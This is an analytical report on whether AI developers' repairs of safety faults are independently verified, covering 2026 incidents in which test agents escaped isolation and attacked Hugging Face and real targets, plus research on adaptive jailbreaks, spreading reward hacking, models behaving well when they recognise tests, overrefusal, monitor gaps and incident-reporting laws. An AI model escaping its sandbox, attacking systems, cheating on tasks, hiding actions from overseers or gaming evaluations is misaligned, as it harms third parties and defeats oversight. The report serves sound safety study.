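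Anthropic described a similar collaboration in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both bodies tested several versions of the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from misuse. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack without fixing the underlying weakness. FDA inspectors also expect drug factories to fix the underlying problem. Anthropic did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the change, or the dates of individual fixes.

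### The Hugging Face incident

In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The models ran as *agents*, programs that do long tasks without step-by-step instructions, on computers that should have kept them off the internet. Some reached the internet anyway, and from 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that OpenAI had made a repair just before this happened.

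In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that some agents were reaching the internet. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal server and it failed. The leaders who handled the failure did not know how significant the earlier signs were. Security staff closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server by 8 July, and the tests resumed. The agents regained internet access the same day. OpenAI discovered what they were doing 11 days later, after a security alert.

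The staff had repaired a server, but the larger deficiency was that models were leaving their test environment and nobody was watching for it. Since the problem came back on the first day, a trial restart with someone watching the network would probably have revealed it before the agents reached Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, has criticised the company's decisions on how quickly to resume work "upon partial remediation".

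OpenAI's later response was much broader. It locked away the weights of the main model involved and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), paused *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 26 August it published a full technical report and a list of commitments.

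Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident and published their own report the same day. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another and about 700 that joined the attack. Outsiders have therefore confirmed a good deal about what happened but much less about the repairs.

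| OpenAI's commitment | Progress that OpenAI reported on 26 August | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate risky work from the internet and from other internal networks | Partly in place, with some work still waiting for upgrades | None reported |
| Monitor the written reasoning of advanced models during training and tests that involve tools | Now a requirement | METR and Redwood tested the system only as it stood on 21 July |
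| Train models to stop safely and stay within their permissions | Under way, with some results going into the next models | AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, described below |
| Set clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Under way | None reported |

AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This is the most direct outside evidence on that commitment, and it is unfavourable. It does not prove that the new training failed, because Astra is also more capable than its predecessors and OpenAI may have added only part of the training by then.

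OpenAI's own evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it had used the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may resemble a re-test on questions the developer has already seen. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Much of the problem was therefore that OpenAI had not applied its existing protections to its internal tests.

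Some of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that the new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An evaluator could stage incidents without warning and check whether OpenAI stops them within an hour.

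In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. Before the report came out, in late August, OpenAI announced that it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. METR's testers had three weeks of deep access and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). The testers are best placed to check the patches because they already know the system, and a short return visit could be enough.

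### The UK institute's pause

AISI had to fix its own testing setup that summer. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond their task and used the internet access AISI had deliberately left open to act against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm.

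AISI published an account of the incident a week later and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can intervene during a test, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests. On 1 October it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three. It was then able to resume most of its work, and listed what remained to be done.

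This is the clearest public example among the AI cases of an interim measure with conditions for lifting it. AISI suspended an important part of its work for about two months, named the conditions at the start and reported on each of them. The British police chiefs who reversed their face recognition threshold did none of this. OpenAI's plans after the same incident were vaguer. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks", but did not say what result would complete the review.

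AISI's conditions still have a weakness, because they describe measures to introduce rather than results to achieve. An institute can install a monitor that misses most of the violations it should catch. A stronger condition would require the monitor to stop a set number of staged violations. If it stopped all 60 in a test of 60, AISI could be 95 percent confident that the monitor would miss no more than about 5 percent of similar violations.

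AISI also decided for itself that it had met the conditions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, but that help was not an audit. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently and was still settling the scope.

Anthropic also examined the Mythos 5 runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared on 23 October together with a separate AISI investigation. Anthropic had already blamed this incident and several others partly on two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that its earlier system cards had described both faults. Publishing a known fault is useful to readers, but it can also give the impression that the fault has been fixed.

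### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews some of them. METR reviewed a report dated 11 February 2026 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version dated 3 March, and published both reviews with an explanation of the differences (METR, 2026). It followed the same procedure for a report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and promised a further review if changes in the public version affected its opinion (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see how Anthropic responded to criticism. However, METR was reassessing Anthropic's argument, which Anthropic can improve without making the model any safer.

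METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that there was a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

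The conclusion and the criticism are compatible, but the conclusion applies only for a short time. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, Anthropic needs better evidence before each substantially more capable model. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Anthropic commented on the review before publication, and METR made small changes to the wording and method but none to its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply with dates for closing each gap, as a drug factory would be expected to send after an FDA inspection. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic did announce that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team (reported by Kanehiro Akinai, 2026, for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun). This should help METR check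 future claims, but it does not supply the missing evidence for the August claim.

METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in November after a separate investigation with extensive access to internal data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

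Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its October review is fairly good evidence that these ties do not stop it from criticising Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that the evidence is inadequate but cannot make Anthropic produce more or hold back a model in the meantime.

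### The cases side by side

| Case | Who found the problem | First action | Outside test of the repair | Main gap in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | Two days after full release | None reported | Scores for the withdrawn and restored versions |
| Early Claude Opus 4, by May 2025 | Apollo Research | Before release | None by Apollo reported | Apollo's view of the released version |
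| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Fix within one business day | None reported | Whether the attack still worked |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | AISI | Repairs between rounds | AISI, repeatedly | Success rates for each round |
| Anthropic's filters, by September 2025 | CAISI and AISI | No dates given | Both, on several versions | Success rates and dates |
| OpenAI's test environment, July 2026 | OpenAI | Server rebuilt within four days of failing, problem back the same day | None reported for most later changes | Proof that the new isolation works |
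| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | AISI | Contained in about an hour | METR review planned | How well the new monitoring works |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood | No dates given | METR has not evaluated the patches | Most of the 61-page report |
| Anthropic's misalignment evidence, October 2026 | METR | More access for METR | Not yet possible | A dated plan for better evidence |

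A developer's response time is a poor guide to whether the repair worked. In these cases, the one-day fix has no reported re-test, and the best evidence of improvement comes from a collaboration that lasted about four months. Part of the reason may be that a weakness in a filter takes longer to repair than a software flaw.

### Failures that nobody reports

Outside testers repeatedly attacked the repaired safeguards in two of these nine cases. The nine are not a random sample of the faults testers have found, so the share can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI alone with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The public can follow only a few of them from discovery to repair.

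Selective disclosure can make follow-up look much better than it is. Suppose testers find 100 faults and developers follow up 40 of them well. If developers publish a quarter of the good cases and one in 20 of the others, readers will see ten good cases and three bad ones. The rate of good follow-up will appear to be 77 percent instead of 40 percent.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction, because dramatic failures attract more attention than quiet repairs. Faults that harm an outsider are especially hard to keep private. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, the public might have learned much less. Unless a law requires a report, a developer can usually decide whether to disclose a fault that stays inside the company.

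A developer that intends to disclose every incident can still miss one. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found those records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. This is a good argument for outside review, because preparing for it exposed the mistake before METR had begun reading.

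All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. Irregular, which found such problems in its own test environments, reports that they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random check of 1,000 simulations would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. A developer's statement that it found no further cases is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also explains how many records it searched and how.

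Commercial relationships also affect disclosure. Irregular waited to publish its report until its customers, the AI developers, had made their public statements, because it wanted to respect their processes. This is understandable for a company that depends on those customers, but it let the developers largely control when the public heard from Irregular.

Government testers depend on developers too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would stop giving AISI new models to test. AISI did not lose all access, since it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. But companies that can refuse tests can also refuse re-tests, and the public may never learn that the tester asked for one.

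### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reason not to publish working attacks. OpenAI omitted attack details and updates on its protections from the ChatGPT Agent system card to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". The details can remain dangerous even after one developer fixes a weakness, because other companies' products may share it.

That reason does not justify withholding most of what a reader needs to judge a fix. An attacker learns very little from the date of a fix, the version that contains it, the name of the tester, or the fact that an attack failed in all 50 new attempts. AISI's incident report gives the number of runs, models and unauthorised actions, so readers can calculate how often each model misbehaved. OpenAI could have published a success rate for each round of AISI's biological tests without describing any of the attacks.

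Anthropic has also withheld information to protect its commercial position. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions could also serve safety, if faster competition would leave every company less time for testing.

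METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the hidden evidence, but they know how much they are taking on trust. The October review had no redactions, but it was based only on Anthropic's own report. Testers with more access may often learn more but be able to publish a smaller share of it. A second reviewer with the same access, such as a government institute, could reduce how much readers have to take on trust.

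Companies may also wait because an investigation is unfinished and early statements can be wrong. On 24 July 2026, OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The report came about a month later, which is quick for a complicated investigation. Accident investigators handle this by publishing preliminary facts and leaving the cause open, as the NTSB did with the Waymo school-bus incident.

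People who defend their own systems may need more detail than the public does. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A developer could first share such details privately with affected companies, then publish them once those companies have fixed their systems.

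## Experiments on repaired AI models: whether the fix holds

Developers who describe their repairs rarely report how often attacks succeeded before and after. Experimental researchers are freer to attack a model, repair it, attack it again and publish all the results. Most of them use small open-weight models because they can modify them. Their results are therefore better evidence of how repairs fail than of how often the leading companies' repairs fail.

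A repaired model can pass its re-test and still be unsafe. The repair may block only the attacks that testers reported, or it may fail once attackers adapt to it. The model may behave well only because it recognises the test. A repair can also stop the attacks but make the model refuse harmless requests. Even a repair that works may be lost in a later version.

### Close variants of a reported attack

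A developer often learns of a weakness from only a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to build a good repair. They put GPT-4o and two small open-weight models behind a filter that screened users' requests, and attacked them with six jailbreak strategies. For their best repair, they took one successful attack from each strategy, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations, and trained the filter on them. They then attacked with 100 new harmful requests for each strategy, and another 100 that used altered versions of the strategy that the filter had not seen.

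The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6 percent for the original strategies and by 93.6 percent for the altered ones, so the share of attacks that survived was 16 times as high for the altered versions. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about once in 500 attempts in its original form and once in 31 in an altered form. Another repair, which looked for suspicious patterns of text, also did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones, so a developer that re-tested only the reported attacks could easily have overrated it.

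These results are fairly encouraging because one example of each strategy produced most of the improvement. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who adapted to the repaired filter's responses.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) examined how repairing a failure affects a model's responses to similar requests. They took four small open-weight models and, for each, 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They repaired the models by *activation steering*, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it is answering and leaves its weights unchanged. They also tested 19 rewordings of each request with the same harmful aim, including paraphrases, translations and versions with spelling mistakes.

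Before the repairs, the models refused between 18 and 40 percent of these harmful requests. With the four steering methods that Canesse and colleagues compared, the models refused between 58 and 96 percent. Even the best combination of model and method failed to refuse about one request in 23, and the worst failed to refuse four in ten.

Before any repair, each model answered all 50 original requests but refused many of the rewordings, because a small change of wording can be enough to trigger a refusal. An evaluator who re-tested with reworded requests would therefore see the failure rate drop from 100 percent to between 60 and 82 percent even if the developer had done nothing. To avoid crediting the developer with that drop, the evaluator has to run the rewordings on both the old and new versions.

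A fault can also change form. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking exercises and tried to stop them from cheating by changing their instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. A re-test that checked only for web searches would have made the repair look better than it was.

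After Kouremetis told the 22 models not to cheat, cheating fell overall by much more than chance would explain, but four models cheated more often. Some of those increases may be due to chance, because the study's 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model at each exercise under each set of instructions.

A repair that holds for a single agent can also fail in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. Rejecting the cheat did not fully solve the problem, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat.

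The habit carried over to a fresh problem with no record of anyone else's attempts. There, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid did not test repaired models, but the results are directly relevant to how developers re-test them. If a developer trained a model not to cheat and then tested one agent at a time, the model could pass but might still cheat when customers ran it in teams. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working in a large group.

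### Attackers who adjust to the repair

Testing a repair with reworded versions of an old attack is still a weaker test than attacking the repair itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks that learned from each attempt, and held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

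The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. A defence that retrains the model let through 2 percent of the fixed attacks and 96 percent of the adaptive ones. The strongest of four separate filters let through 71 percent of the adaptive attacks.

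Knowing how a repair works also helped the attacker. One defence runs the model twice and compares its behaviour in the two runs. Automated attacks beat it 76 percent of the time without using knowledge of its design, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. A re-test by someone who doesn't know what the developer changed can therefore overstate how well the repair will hold once attackers learn the details.

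Human contestants did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of cases, the best automated method succeeded in 69 percent, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the contestants, because hundreds of them were trying and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded.

The success rates are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each original study's own test. But the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is so wide, and appears with so many kinds of defence, that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of a repair. For example, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small component that a developer can add to a model, and reports that the component cut jailbreaks to 0 percent in tests with three standard attacks. One of those attacks revises its wording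 after each refusal, which makes the test harder than a fixed list. But nobody had designed any of the three to beat this patch, and several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also started with near-zero scores.

#### How much layers of protection raise the cost

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how hard each defence was to break. Developers can fairly object that real attackers have limited time and that commercial products combine several safeguards. A filter may catch an attack that gets past the model's training, and the company can ban accounts that keep setting off warnings. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards supports this argument, because universal jailbreaks became harder to develop. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not stop their attacks, but they still consider filters useful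 against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes a contest in which people attacked 24 models between 16 and 27 November. The share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average against Terra and nine against Nemotron.

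That is a real difference in what an attack requires, and it suggests that the best-protected models of late 2026 are much harder to break than the defences in the 2025 study. The results are closer than they look, though, because one set measures the share of attempts that succeed and the other measures whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. At a success rate of 0.3 percent per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

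Banning accounts changes this calculation. Suppose each attempt has a 0.3 percent chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting the account banned. The attacker would succeed before the ban on about 6 percent of accounts, and would need about 18 accounts on average to succeed once. Needing that many accounts would deter many people but probably not a well-organised group.

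Gray Swan's contest compares different models, so it cannot show how much any one layer contributed. To measure that, testers would need to have attackers of similar skill face the same model with and without the new safeguard, and record the time and money each success took. These figures would be more useful than a success rate alone for judging a safeguard meant to slow attackers down.

### Models that recognise the re-test

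A model can also score better after retraining because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of the test scenarios, the testers will measure a failure rate of 8 percent. Suppose retraining then raises its recognition to 80 percent and changes nothing else. The testers will measure 2 percent and conclude that the repair removed three quarters of the fault, but users will still face a failure rate of 10 percent.

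In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied training meant to stop models from *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing their own aims while seeming to cooperate. To see how far recognising a test affected the results, the researchers added or removed passages in the models' written reasoning where a model recognised that it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these edits changed how often the models acted covertly. A fall in covert behaviour after such training may therefore be partly due to a change in whether the model thinks it is being tested, so the developer cannot count all of it as a repair.

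Later work suggests the effect varies considerably between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which similar edits had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic used steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested, and that this made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that gave it the chance.

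Testers could use steering to help check a repair. They would run the faulty and repaired versions of the model as usual, then run both again while using steering to suppress recognition of the test. If the repaired model still behaved well, the repair would probably be genuine. If the fault came back, much of the improvement would have come from recognising the test. Because steering can disrupt a model in other ways, the testers would also need to apply a random adjustment of similar strength and confirm that it did not bring the fault back by itself.

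#### What models leave unmentioned

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". AISI's tests of two Claude models show that this method can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3 percent. But when AISI asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Counting only the remarks would suggest that awareness had fallen by about four fifths, even though the ability to identify a test had more than tripled.

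Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a model to suspect a test it had not noticed earlier. Still, the two results conflict, so a drop in remarks about testing is not good evidence that a re-test is sound.

At least one outside evaluator has judged its results unusable and declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The decision was sensible, but it shows an awkward incentive. If a developer trained the next version to stop making such remarks, the evaluator would lose that warning sign and might issue the assessment.

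Researchers hope to get around this by looking inside the model for awareness of being tested. To test this approach, Donnelly and colleagues trained a mid-sized open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reveal its awareness by putting the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test. They also trained it not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of detection tool, given the model's internal activity but not the symbol's meaning, could predict when the symbol would appear. None did consistently better than chance.

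The experiment provides fairly little evidence about how a model recognises a realistic safety test, because without a hint in its instructions, the trained model mostly reacted to questions that looked like exams. When its instructions told it only that it belonged to the family of models that use the symbol, § appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but in only 5.0 percent of answers to a standard set of harmful requests and 14.8 percent of answers to ordinary users' messages. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the clues were obvious, which makes the tools' failure more worrying. But a tool might do better with a model that developed its awareness naturally.

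In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks it publishes. An outside evaluator who re-tests a repaired model faces the same difficulty unless the developer discloses what kinds of examples it used for the repair.

### Needless refusals and lost ability

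The easiest way to make a model safe is to have it refuse everything, so a re-test with only harmful requests will give a high score to a repair that makes the model refuse too much. Canesse and colleagues tested for this by writing ten harmless look-alikes for each original request. Five kept the request's structure, and five reused its most alarming words, for instance in a question about history or safety. They also measured general ability with MMLU. These are their results for Gemma 4B, a small Google model.

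| Repair method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 points |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 points |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 points |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 points |

AdaSteer and AST performed equally well on harmful requests, but with AST the model refused more than 70 percent of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If a service received a million requests, including 1,000 malicious ones and 10,000 of these harmless look-alikes, either repair would stop about 690 more malicious requests than before. AdaSteer would also refuse about 1,200 more harmless requests, and AST about 7,000 more.

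A test of general ability is a poor substitute for this measurement. CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score but lowered the share of harmless look-alikes that the model answered by 22 percentage points. AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU score by ten points but the share of look-alikes answered by only four. A developer could make either repair seem to have almost no side effects by reporting only the smaller change.

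An automated classifier decided which answers counted as refusals. It agreed with human judges on about 93 percent of a sample of 202 answers, so its errors cannot account for differences this large. The leading commercial models are less certain to show the same pattern, because they are far larger than the models in the experiment and their developers rarely describe their repairs in enough detail to compare. The same tests would work just as well on commercial models.

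In the *Rapid Response* experiments, every repair also made the models refuse more ordinary requests. The best repair, a filter, raised refusals only slightly, partly because Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals near the original level. They also suspected that the filter had an advantage because its training data included messages from the same collection of user conversations used to measure refusals. A re-test should therefore use both harmless and harmful requests that the developer has not seen.

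Some groups of users will feel a fix's side effects much more than others. A filter that blocks questions about toxic gases may be a small nuisance to most people but a serious problem for a chemistry teacher or a poison control centre. An average refusal rate over all users would hide this difference.

### Later versions and Gray Swan's tracker

Even a repair that is precise today may not survive the next release. A steering repair depends on the internal workings of one version, so the developer will probably have to fit it again after retraining the model. A repair in the weights is more likely to carry over, but later training can weaken it. People have deliberately trained the safeguards out of thousands of open-weight models, and a developer could do some of the same damage by accident while teaching its model something else. A newer system can also be worse than an older one in some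 respect, as the tests of ChatGPT Agent showed.

Catching such losses requires running the same tests on every version. Gray Swan is trying to do this in public with a tracker that has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company keeps the test questions private, as NIST does with its photographs.

One of the benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a good score. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

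Results varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Rates can also differ between models from the same company. In reports dated six days apart, Gray Swan measured 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. A customer who switches from one to the other can't assume that a test of the first applies to the second.

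The tracker can also show change over time. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1 percent. The drop suggests progress, but the comparison cannot show whether Anthropic repaired a particular fault or improved the model in general, because Opus 5.5 is a new model. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so a later repair that halved its cheating could easily go unnoticed.

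To verify a particular fix, Gray Swan would have to test the faulty and repaired versions under the same settings, with the filters and standing instructions that customers get. It would need enough runs to detect a difference between the two, and new private scenarios built around the reported fault, because 25 scenarios about cheating in general may barely test for it. It would also have to include harmless tasks, in case the repaired agent had merely become too cautious to do its job.

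The tracker's measures of misuse would need to add a test of repeated attempts. For chemical weapons, the tracker reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, which was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a single attempt is a lenient test of a repair. Gray Swan already runs contests that attract thousands of skilled attackers. If it told them what the developer had changed and let them attack the model from before and after the repair, it could measure how many more attempts they need to break the repaired version.

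Keeping the scenarios private protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging whether it resembles the original fault. The evaluator who found the fault could review the scenarios in confidence and publish an opinion on them. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it funds its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on such conflicts. If a developer paid Gray Swan to test a repair, readers could trust the result more if the contract required publication even when the repair failed.

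## What laws, standards and company policies require after a finding

As of December 2026, hardly any rule obliges a developer to have an outside tester, such as Gray Swan, check a repaired model. Laws on advanced AI give developers deadlines for reporting serious incidents but are much vaguer about repairs. None of the laws below sets a deadline for an outsider to confirm that a repair works.

### The duty to report

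California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

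Most test findings do not meet the definition of an incident. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or from losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

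In the hypothetical toxic-gas case, the developer would not have to report the incident to California because nobody was hurt. The incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face comes closer to California's definition of a reportable incident, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive. Lawyers could still dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

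New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same definition but sets a deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duties under it yet. The state is still building the staff to enforce it. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

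Both states require the developer to report only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to describe a repair or update the report, though it "may" amend the report if it learns more. New York's office could change this without a new law, because it can write rules that require "post-critical safety incident information".

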